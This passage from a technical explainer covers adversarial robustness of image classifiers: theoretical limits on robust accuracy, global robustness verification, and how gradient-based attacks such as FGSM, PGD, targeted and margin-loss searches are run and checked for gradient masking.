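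*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) uses a weaker condition, which allows wrong predictions on up to a chosen share of each ball. The upper limit on accuracy rises as that share increases.

### When almost every input is near a boundary

Other arguments start from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In many such spaces, if a set holds half of the probability, nearly all the rest lies close to it. This property is called concentration of measure.

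In a picture of pure noise, each of n pixel values is an independent random number between 0 and 1. About half of such pictures have an average brightness below 0.5. The shortest way to get a brighter picture below 0.5 is to darken all its pixels equally, which takes an ℓ2 change of about $(S - n/2)/\sqrt{n}$, where S is the sum of the pixel values. S has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/12}$, so the required change has a standard deviation of about 0.29, whatever n is. Fewer than one picture in 3,000 needs a change larger than 1, which is small compared with the typical distance of about 22.6 between two noise pictures with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

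Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), turn this into a theorem about classifiers. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the unit cube of possible images, where a uniform spread has density 1. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random input of the class is either misclassified or within ε of an input with a different prediction, with probability at least

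$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This is the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who correct a typing error in the original statement. The proof has three steps:

1. Inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube.
2. By concentration, the inputs further than ε from that half fill at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of the cube.
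3. The density of the class is at most U, so at most U times that volume of its probability lies there. All its other inputs are misclassified or within ε of a different prediction.

For a uniform spread, U is 1, and the bound is about 85% at ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, and more than 99% at ε = 1. The bound applies even to a perfect classifier, whose prediction changes only when the true class changes. So for data like this, balls of these sizes are too large, because most of them include inputs from another class.

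Related results depend on the classifier making some errors. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres in d dimensions. If a model misclassifies a small constant fraction of one sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The bound doesn't apply to a model that classifies every point correctly, which is possible here by measuring the distance from the centre. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to any imperfect classifier whose inputs come from a sufficiently concentrated distribution.

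Whether this applies to photographs depends on how they are spread out. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that the argument fails if natural images lie deep inside their class's region, even when most points in that region are near its edge. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the spread by computing, for each class, the volume of the smallest box that was aligned with the directions in which the images vary most and held all of them. The volume was $e^{-\lambda n}$, with λ averaging 0.80 for pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

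A class confined to such a small volume must have an enormous density somewhere. At 32 × 32 pixels, U is at least $e^{0.80 \times 3072}$, a number with more than a thousand digits. The bound is then negative, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise. The measurement needs more images than dimensions, so it used about a hundred altered copies of each seed picture, and the real class may be more spread out than these copies. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to guarantee anything at ε = 0.5.

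Pal and colleagues, whose theorem motivated the measurement, proved that a small volume is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but sufficient only if the classes are also far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that separation generally intractable to check for real images.

### Accuracy against robustness

A task may have accurate classifiers and robust classifiers but none that is both. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a simple example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The true class is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the true class with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of, say, 10,000 weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the true class.

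A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right less often, but a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

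No classifier can combine the two advantages. Some inputs have a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. Without an attack, these inputs come from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they come from class +1, in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier has no way to distinguish the two cases, so following the strong feature gains at most 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

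Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and found that image datasets have wide gaps between classes. These results are the usual reply to the argument above, but the theorem needs a gap between all possible inputs of the two classes, and a gap between samples does not establish one. If we draw 10,000 examples of each class from the distribution just described, the closest pair of opposite examples will almost certainly be more than 4 apart under ℓ∞, over sixty times the attacker's budget, because so many features vary independently. The samples would therefore count as well separated by the same test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution they came from.

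Human performance is better evidence that photographs are unlike this example. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, raters could still recognise most of the perturbed images that the model got wrong. Those perturbations targeted the model, so people could do worse on perturbations designed to fool them. Still, the model itself seems to cause much of its shortfall.

### Networks as they are

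In practice, attackers routinely find adversarial examples near ordinary test inputs, even for networks trained to resist them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections, using four architectures and four resolutions. Each network had adversarial training, one of two kinds of image clean-up, or no defence. At higher resolutions, a smaller average change per pixel was generally enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

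Unlike the theorem, this observation may stop being true. Certified accuracy has risen slowly since 2017. Yang and colleagues also included CIFAR-10's test images in a network's training data and showed that an ordinary architecture can be almost perfectly robust on that test set.

### Conditions that can hold everywhere

Some researchers have kept the requirement that a condition hold at every input and weakened the condition until a useful classifier can meet it.

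A condition that limits the change in the scores, rather than requiring a constant prediction, can hold at every input. Two inputs within ε of each other may then receive different classes, as long as no score differs by more than δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a condition of this type for all inputs in a rectangular box. The classifier with score $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ meets it everywhere if δ is at least 3ε, because an ℓ∞ change of ε moves the score by at most 3ε. But next to the boundary, a tiny change in score can flip the prediction, which is why Izza and Marques-Silva consider this condition unsuitable for classification.

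Another way is to let the classifier abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an "abstain" class and requires only that two inputs within ε of each other never receive two different real classes. The network computes a limit on how fast its scores can change, and abstains when that limit would allow an input change of size ε to erase the top class's lead. For the one-feature rule at ε = 0.1, it would abstain between about 0.595 and 0.795, so an attacker would have to change the feature by about 0.2 to get from one real class to the other. The training point at 0.7 would then get no answer. A classifier that always abstains also meets the condition, so users need to know how often a classifier answers.

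The condition can also be limited to confident predictions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways to do this, defining confidence as the softmax probability of the predicted class. Under the asymmetric condition, every input within ε of a confidently classified input must receive the same class as that input. Under the symmetric condition, two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same class if both are classified confidently. The paper introduces the symmetric condition because the asymmetric one forbids even a change to a low-confidence prediction, which a cautious user would reject or pass to a person anyway.

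With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the same two-feature classifier makes a confident prediction when its score is above log 3 ≈ 1.10 or below −1.10. The asymmetric condition therefore holds for ε up to about 1.10/3 ≈ 0.37. The score must change by more than 2.20 to go from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other, so the symmetric condition holds for ε up to about 0.73. Neither condition guarantees a constant prediction around the point (0.6, 0.5), where the confidence is only 0.67.

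Checking these conditions is harder than checking a single ball, because both inputs can be anywhere. Athavale and colleagues built a tool, TwoSafe, that passes two boxes of inputs through two copies of the network. At each layer, it computes limits on each copy's values and separate, tighter limits on the difference between the copies. If the final limits rule out a violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise, unless it has found a real violation, TwoSafe splits the boxes and tries again. It handled networks with up to 500 ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), compared with 15 for the previous verifier.

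| Task of the network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Lowest threshold proved, asymmetric | Lowest threshold proved, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

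These guarantees cover whole regions of inputs, but only for small networks and very small changes. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range, compared with about 3% for the usual 8/255 on images. At an ε of 0.01, TwoSafe found a violation of the symmetric condition at a threshold of 0.6 and ran out of time at 0.7 and 0.8. The conditions compare predictions only with each other, so a network can meet them while making a confident prediction that is wrong throughout a ball.

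### From every input to a share of inputs

The alternative is to keep the original condition and drop the demand that it hold everywhere. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, take this route because they regard a network that is robust everywhere as unrealistic for many applications. They measure the probability that an input drawn from a distribution D has a violation in its ball. With the constant-and-correct condition, one minus this probability is the robust accuracy:

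$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x') = c(x) \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) starts from the same quantity, the probability that a randomly chosen input is correctly classified and has no adversarial example.

Unavoidable failures lower a rate such as robust accuracy only in proportion to how often they occur in the data. The one-feature rule fails at every point within ε of 0.6946. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class also switches at 0.6946, the rule's robust accuracy is 1 − 2ε for small ε, or 80% at ε = 0.1 and 99% at ε = 0.005. If no inputs occur near the boundary, the rate can be 100% even though the rule isn't globally robust.

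Li and colleagues show that the share of failures is the share of inputs that the classifier misclassifies without perturbation, plus the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

The choice of D matters as much as the choice of ε. Li and colleagues reject a uniform distribution over all possible images because almost all of them would be noise. They prefer a program that can generate as many new examples of each class as they need. Most evaluators use a test set. If a camera in use produces darker or blurrier pictures than those in the test set, more of them may lie close to the boundary, and their rate may be lower.

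## Searching a ball for a violation by maximising the loss

The ball around a test image contains far too many inputs to check one by one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that the worst case in a ball is usually intractable to compute exactly, whereas estimating an average over random perturbations takes only a few hundred or a few thousand samples. But an average reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random tests, a million tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

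Evaluators therefore search the ball by starting at one point and moving towards inputs with higher loss until they find an error or run out of steps.

### Replacing the error with the loss

The evaluator wants to maximise the error, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, but the error's gradient doesn't show which way to move the input. For example, the classifier with score $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ correctly predicts the true class, +1, at (0.6, 0.5) and at every input close by, so the error is 0 at all of them and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero everywhere else except on the decision boundary, where the error jumps and has no gradient.

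The cross-entropy loss changes smoothly. Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) leaves the error at 0 but raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.47, so the move was in a useful direction. Attacks therefore solve a substitute problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x + \delta), y)$$

Here f stands for the network's scores, because the loss can't be computed from the predicted class alone. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) calls a solution an ε-constrained perturbation, to distinguish it from a minimal perturbation, the smallest one that crosses the decision boundary.

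### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues solved the problem approximately by treating the loss as linear near x. Write g for its gradient there. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

Under ℓ∞, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others. The best choice is ε where $g_i$ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

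$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon\left(|g_1| + \dots + |g_n|\right) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation points along the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ to first order. Under ℓ1, it changes only the entry whose gradient is largest in absolute value, by $\varepsilon$.

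Choosing the signs at random instead typically changes the linearised loss by only $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient entries all have the same magnitude, this is about 1/55 of the FGSM gain.

At (0.6, 0.5), the gradient of the loss is about (−0.66, 0.33), so FGSM lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. With ε = 0.25, it reaches (0.35, 0.75), where z = −0.05 and the prediction is wrong. The loss rises by 0.32, more than the 0.25 that the linear approximation predicts. With ε = 0.2, FGSM reaches (0.4, 0.7), where z = 0.1 and the prediction is still correct. This smaller ball contains no violation, because the robust radius at (0.6, 0.5) is about 0.233. For a linear classifier with two classes, a single FGSM step always finds the worst input in the ball if every input in the ball is valid.

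For other networks, the step is only a guess based on the slope at x, but it often works. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM's main advantage is speed, as Carlini and Wagner stress, and a network that withstands it may still have many adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues give the example of a defence that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban tested only with FGSM, reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

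### How one step can miss

Suppose a single number δ controls the perturbation, with ε = 1, and the score of the true class relative to its only rival is

$$z(\delta) = 0.2 - \delta + \delta^2$$

The prediction is correct when z is positive. At δ = 0, the score falls as δ increases, so FGSM takes the largest allowed step, to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts a score of −0.8 there, but the curve turns back up and the score is 0.2, the same as at δ = 0. FGSM therefore misses the errors, which all lie between δ ≈ 0.28 and δ ≈ 0.72.

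Smaller steps find a violation. With steps of 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, the search goes from 0 to 0.25, where z = 0.0125, and then to 0.5, where z = −0.05. Repeating steps of size 1 would not find it, because the search would move from 0 to 1, where the slope has the opposite sign, then return to 0 and alternate between the two forever.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

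Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the small step and corrects the input whenever it leaves the ball. (The name comes from minimisation. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) A typical version works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball. Under ℓ∞, add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value. Clip the values to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.
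2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. Under ℓ∞, add α·sign(g). Under ℓ2, add α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project the result onto the ball. Under ℓ∞, move any value that is more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value. Under ℓ2, if the perturbation is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Clip the values to the valid range again. This cannot push the input out of the ball, because the original values were valid.
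6. If the prediction is wrong, stop and keep the input as an adversarial example. Otherwise return to step 2, until the search has taken K steps.
7. If K steps find nothing, return to step 1 with a new random start, up to a chosen number of restarts.

An image counts as robust against the attack only if the attack fails from every starting point. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 20 steps of 2/255, enough to cross the ball two and a half times. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 and three random starts on small pictures of clothing. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes PGD as a canonical method.

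The settings matter a great deal. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Every row uses the same network, so the drop from 95.6% to 89.3% comes entirely from better searching. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

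Restarts help because the loss has many local maxima, inputs from which every small step lowers the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that attacks using only gradients would not find much better maxima than PGD. Their evidence is about the loss, however, and two inputs with nearly the same loss can receive different predictions.

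Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the popular search settings were suboptimal for every model they had tested over the previous year. Those settings use the sign of the cross-entropy loss's gradient to take steps of a fixed size, about ε/10. The researchers usually start instead with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the search and again after three quarters. They recommend tuning these choices for each model.

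### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

The searches so far are untargeted, since any wrong prediction counts as a success. A targeted search looks for an input that the classifier assigns to one chosen wrong class t. It can lower the loss computed as if t were the true label, or raise the difference $z_t - z_y$ between the logits of t and the true class y. Targeted searches are useful when only one kind of error matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious files classified as harmless, but may not care about harmless files classified as malicious.

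Robust accuracy counts every wrong prediction, so an untargeted search seems the natural choice. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a cheaper and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted search for every wrong class. Gowal and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional classifier that has three classes. Here is a version of their example with numbers added. The true class A has a logit of 0 throughout, the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, and the other logits are

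$$z_B = -0.5 + 0.4\delta, \qquad z_C = -0.5 - 0.7\delta$$

Class B never overtakes A, since its logit reaches only −0.1, at δ = 1. Class C overtakes A, with a logit of 0.2 at δ = −1. Suppose an untargeted search raises whichever wrong logit is currently higher. If it starts at a positive δ, B's logit is higher, so the search moves to δ = 1 and fails. If it starts at a negative δ, C's logit is higher, so the search moves to δ = −1 and succeeds. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two random starts succeed 75% of the time. Two targeted searches, one for B and one for C, always succeed, because the search for C moves towards δ = −1 from any start.

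The same thing happens whenever the logits are linear throughout the ball. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then linear too, so a search that follows its slope cannot get stuck below its highest value. But the largest of several linear functions can have several peaks, and an untargeted search may climb the wrong one. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for such a classifier with K classes, K − 1 targeted searches always find the worst input. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, untargeted PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong class was within reach. An untargeted search is therefore most likely to miss adversarial examples when the classifier is good and makes few confusions.

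Deep networks are not linear, so the proof doesn't cover them, but adversarial training tends to make them closer to linear around the data. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues compared tuned untargeted PGD with targeted searches that used the same total computation. The targeted searches reduced accuracy slightly more, to 44.05% against 44.51% for the first network and 53.07% against 53.70% for the second. On MNIST, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy slightly more, to 88.21% against 88.43%. The MNIST network was less linear near its test images, and Gowal and colleagues think that many random starts mattered more there than the choice of target.

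These differences are small, but they can affect comparisons between networks. On ImageNet, a network with "denoising" layers appeared more robust than a standard one under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the targeted searches. Targeting every wrong class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but targeting only the two wrong classes with the highest logits worked better than untargeted PGD with the same amount of computation.

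Testing with a single random target is not enough to show that an image is robust. If an evaluator picks one of 999 wrong classes and the search fails, the image may still be easy to push into one of the other 998.

### When a higher loss is not an error

Even a search that finds the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball can miss a misclassification, because a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. With three classes, suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.35 and the others 0.33 and 0.32. The prediction is correct, and the loss is 1.05. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.55, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80.

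This can happen only when the loss is between log 2 and log K. The prediction is always correct below that range and always wrong above it, where the true class has less than 1/K of the probability. The two limits are equal when there are only two classes, so the problem disappears. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the range is 0.69 to 6.91.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, report a case from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For one perturbed version of an image, the network gave the true class a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival 20.24%, so the prediction was correct, with a loss of 1.196. For another version of the same image, the probabilities were 34.74% and 57.45%, so the prediction was wrong, even though the loss was lower, at 1.057. To measure how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues trained several networks adversarially and looked for images on which PGD failed but Carlini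 and Wagner's attack succeeded within the same ball. They found about 200 for each of three networks. PGD's failed perturbations had losses about 0.1 higher on average than the successful ones. Liu and colleagues put the overall frequency of such cases at 1.5% to 3%.

In these cases, PGD might have found an error if it had climbed further. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example in which climbing further cannot help. Their classifier takes two inputs and has the logits

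$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The unperturbed input is (0, −1), its true class is class 1, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8. The highest loss in the ball, about 0.97, is at (0, −0.2). The logits there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is correct. But the ball also contains (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier wrongly predicts class 3 there, at a loss of only 0.92.

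A search that starts at the unperturbed input goes straight to (0, −0.2) without reaching the misclassified input. One that starts at the misclassified input moves away from it to the same point, where the loss is higher. This is a good reason to check the prediction after every step, as in the algorithm above, instead of only at the last input or the one with the highest loss.

Robey and colleagues trace the problem to using the same loss for opposite purposes. The cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error, because a wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most one half. Training lowers this bound, and a low enough bound guarantees a low error. An attack raises the bound, but this doesn't guarantee an error, which can stay at 0 as the bound increases.

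### The margin loss

The remedy is to climb a quantity whose sign matches the error. The margin loss is the negative of the margin:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$$

If the maximum of this loss over the ball is positive, the input that attains it is an adversarial example; if the maximum is negative, the ball contains none. In the three-class linear example, the maximum is about 0.13, at the misclassified input that maximising the cross-entropy misses.

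A formula in Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, clarifies how the two losses are related. Write $p_{\max}$ for the highest probability of any wrong class. Then

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log p_y + \log p_{\max}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which rises whenever the true class loses probability, even if that probability is spread evenly over the wrong classes. The second term rises when probability concentrates on one wrong class, which is necessary to change the prediction.

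Taking the maximum over wrong classes again creates separate peaks that can trap an untargeted search. Robey and colleagues therefore run one search for each wrong class, raising $z_t - z_y$, and keep the best result. They call this attack BETA, for best targeted attack. It resembles the method of Gowal and colleagues, but Robey and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and not only linear ones, the substitute problem is equivalent to finding an error. The proof assumes that each search finds the true maximum. Gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee this, so the search can still be unreliable even though the margin loss gives it the right goal.

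On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA found almost as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack and ran about five times faster on average. The robust accuracies it gave were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. Another attack that targets each class in turn did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine models, so the advantage does not seem to depend on BETA's particular method of gradient ascent.

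The choice of loss matters more for some models than for others. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss usually work about equally well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested 43 published models with several versions of PGD. Under the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy, the models averaged 54.84% accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Some of those models had gradient masking, which can affect one loss more than another, so the mismatch may explain only part of the gap.

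Liu and colleagues found both patterns on CIFAR-10 with one architecture. After ordinary adversarial training, the network misclassified 56.55% of the test images under PGD on the cross-entropy and 56.28% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each attack also found errors on more than 1.5% of the images that the other missed. After MART, a variant of adversarial training, the error rates were 48.47% under PGD and 53.70% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have overstated the second network's robust accuracy by at least five points, and most of its large apparent improvement over the first network would have been an artefact of the attack.

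*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but weaker than cross-entropy on some models. Switching from one loss to the other during a search gave a stronger attack than either alone, and lowered measured accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

### Consequences for training and for comparing models

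Adversarial training uses the same search. If the network already classifies the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy correctly, training on it may not correct a nearby error. Robey and colleagues argue that this causes robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on test images peaks during training and then declines. In their alternative, the attacker maximises the margin loss separately for each wrong class, while training minimises the cross-entropy at the strongest perturbation.

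They trained two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps in each case, and tested them with 40 steps of PGD:

| Attack used in training | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 45.91% | 39.45% |
| BETA | 45.22% | 45.00% |

The decline almost disappears, but the best result does not improve. An evaluator who keeps the best version of each network would see little difference between the two methods. BETA also takes considerably more computation. The experiment changes both the loss and the number of searches per image, so it can't show that the mismatch alone causes the decline.

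Average loss is a poor measure of robustness even with the margin loss. Suppose one classifier's highest margin loss in the ball is −0.1 at each of two test images, and another's is −5 at the first image and 1 at the second. The first classifier is correct throughout both balls. The second has an adversarial example for the second image, but its average is lower, at −2 rather than −0.1. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that the only losses that always rank classifiers in the order of their robust error are positive multiples of the error itself, with or without a fixed amount added for each label. With cross-entropy or the margin loss, a classifier that is wrong somewhere in almost every ball can have a lower worst-case loss than one that is never wrong. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy ranked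 in the opposite order from the error.

Durgule saw a milder version of this when he recorded the loss at every step of PGD. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, but they differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong prediction. The loss is useful for guiding the search, but the evaluator should record whether the search found a wrong prediction.

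## Checking that the search did not fail

When an attack finds a wrong prediction inside the ball, anyone can confirm it by measuring the distance from the original input and running the classifier once. For 8-bit images, this check should come after rounding the pixel values. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding undid 8.3% of the examples that an older attack had found for MNIST's training digits. When an attack finds nothing, the output doesn't show whether the input is robust or the search was too weak. The evaluator counts the input as robust in both cases, so the measured share of robust inputs can be too high for the images tested, but not too low.

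*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence (a training method or network design meant to make a classifier robust), whereas the defence's creator has to show that no attack can work.

### A classifier that stops the search

Take the classifier with score $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ and multiply its score by 1,000. The sign of the score stays the same everywhere, so every prediction and every robust radius stays the same too. At (0.6, 0.5), with true class +1, the score rises from 0.7 to 700, and the exact loss is

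$$L = \log(1 + e^{-700}) \approx 10^{-304}$$

Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores this loss as 0 and rounds $p_y$ to 1. The gradient, $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$, is then exactly (0, 0). PGD moves each input by the step size times the sign of its gradient, and the sign of 0 is 0, so a search that starts at (0.6, 0.5) stays there. With ε = 0.25, the evaluator would count the classifier as robust at this point, although the ball contains the misclassified point (0.35, 0.75), which a single FGSM step finds for the unscaled classifier.

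Random starts help little. The computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 wherever the scaled score exceeds about 17, and only about 0.45% of the ball has a lower score, so twenty random starts would find an error about 9% of the time.

Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradients are useless to an attack but the adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein found it in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network's logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. An attack that maximized the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

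### How published rates fell

Bastani and colleagues warned in 2016 that researchers were testing their networks with the same attack they had used in training. They took LeNet, a small network for MNIST, and measured how often two attacks changed its prediction within an ℓ∞ distance of 20/255. One attack came from Szegedy and colleagues. The other was their own, which solves a linear program in the region around the image where the network is linear. They then retrained LeNet for two rounds on the examples from each attack.

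| Network | Test digits with an example found by the older attack | Found by the linear-programming attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older attack's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining on the older attack's examples removed a quarter of the failures found by that attack, but less than 3% of those found by the stronger attack. This overfitting to the older attack is avoidable, since training on the stronger attack's examples helped against both. The choice of attack for testing mattered even more than the choice for training. A single signed-gradient step found an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 test digits.

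By 2018, iterative attacks such as PGD were the standard test, and new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to masked gradients that followed from their design. The paper describes three causes and a way around each:

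- Shattered gradients come from a component with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, its output is constant between jumps and its gradient is zero. The attack keeps the rounding when it computes the prediction, but treats it as the identity when it computes the gradient. This works because the rounded image is close to the original. The technique's name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
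- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random on every run. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long computation on each input, such as an optimisation loop. The attack writes the input as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop leaves x unchanged, and searches over z.

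These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the ε set in each defence's own paper. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, which was tested on MNIST. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the papers had also combined theirs with adversarial training. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences without masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

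Researchers responded by testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model. The original papers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the original papers, usually plain gradient ascent with a better loss.

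Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate what share of all defences would fail, but it shows that a failed adaptive attack by a defence's own creators is weak evidence of robustness.

### AutoAttack

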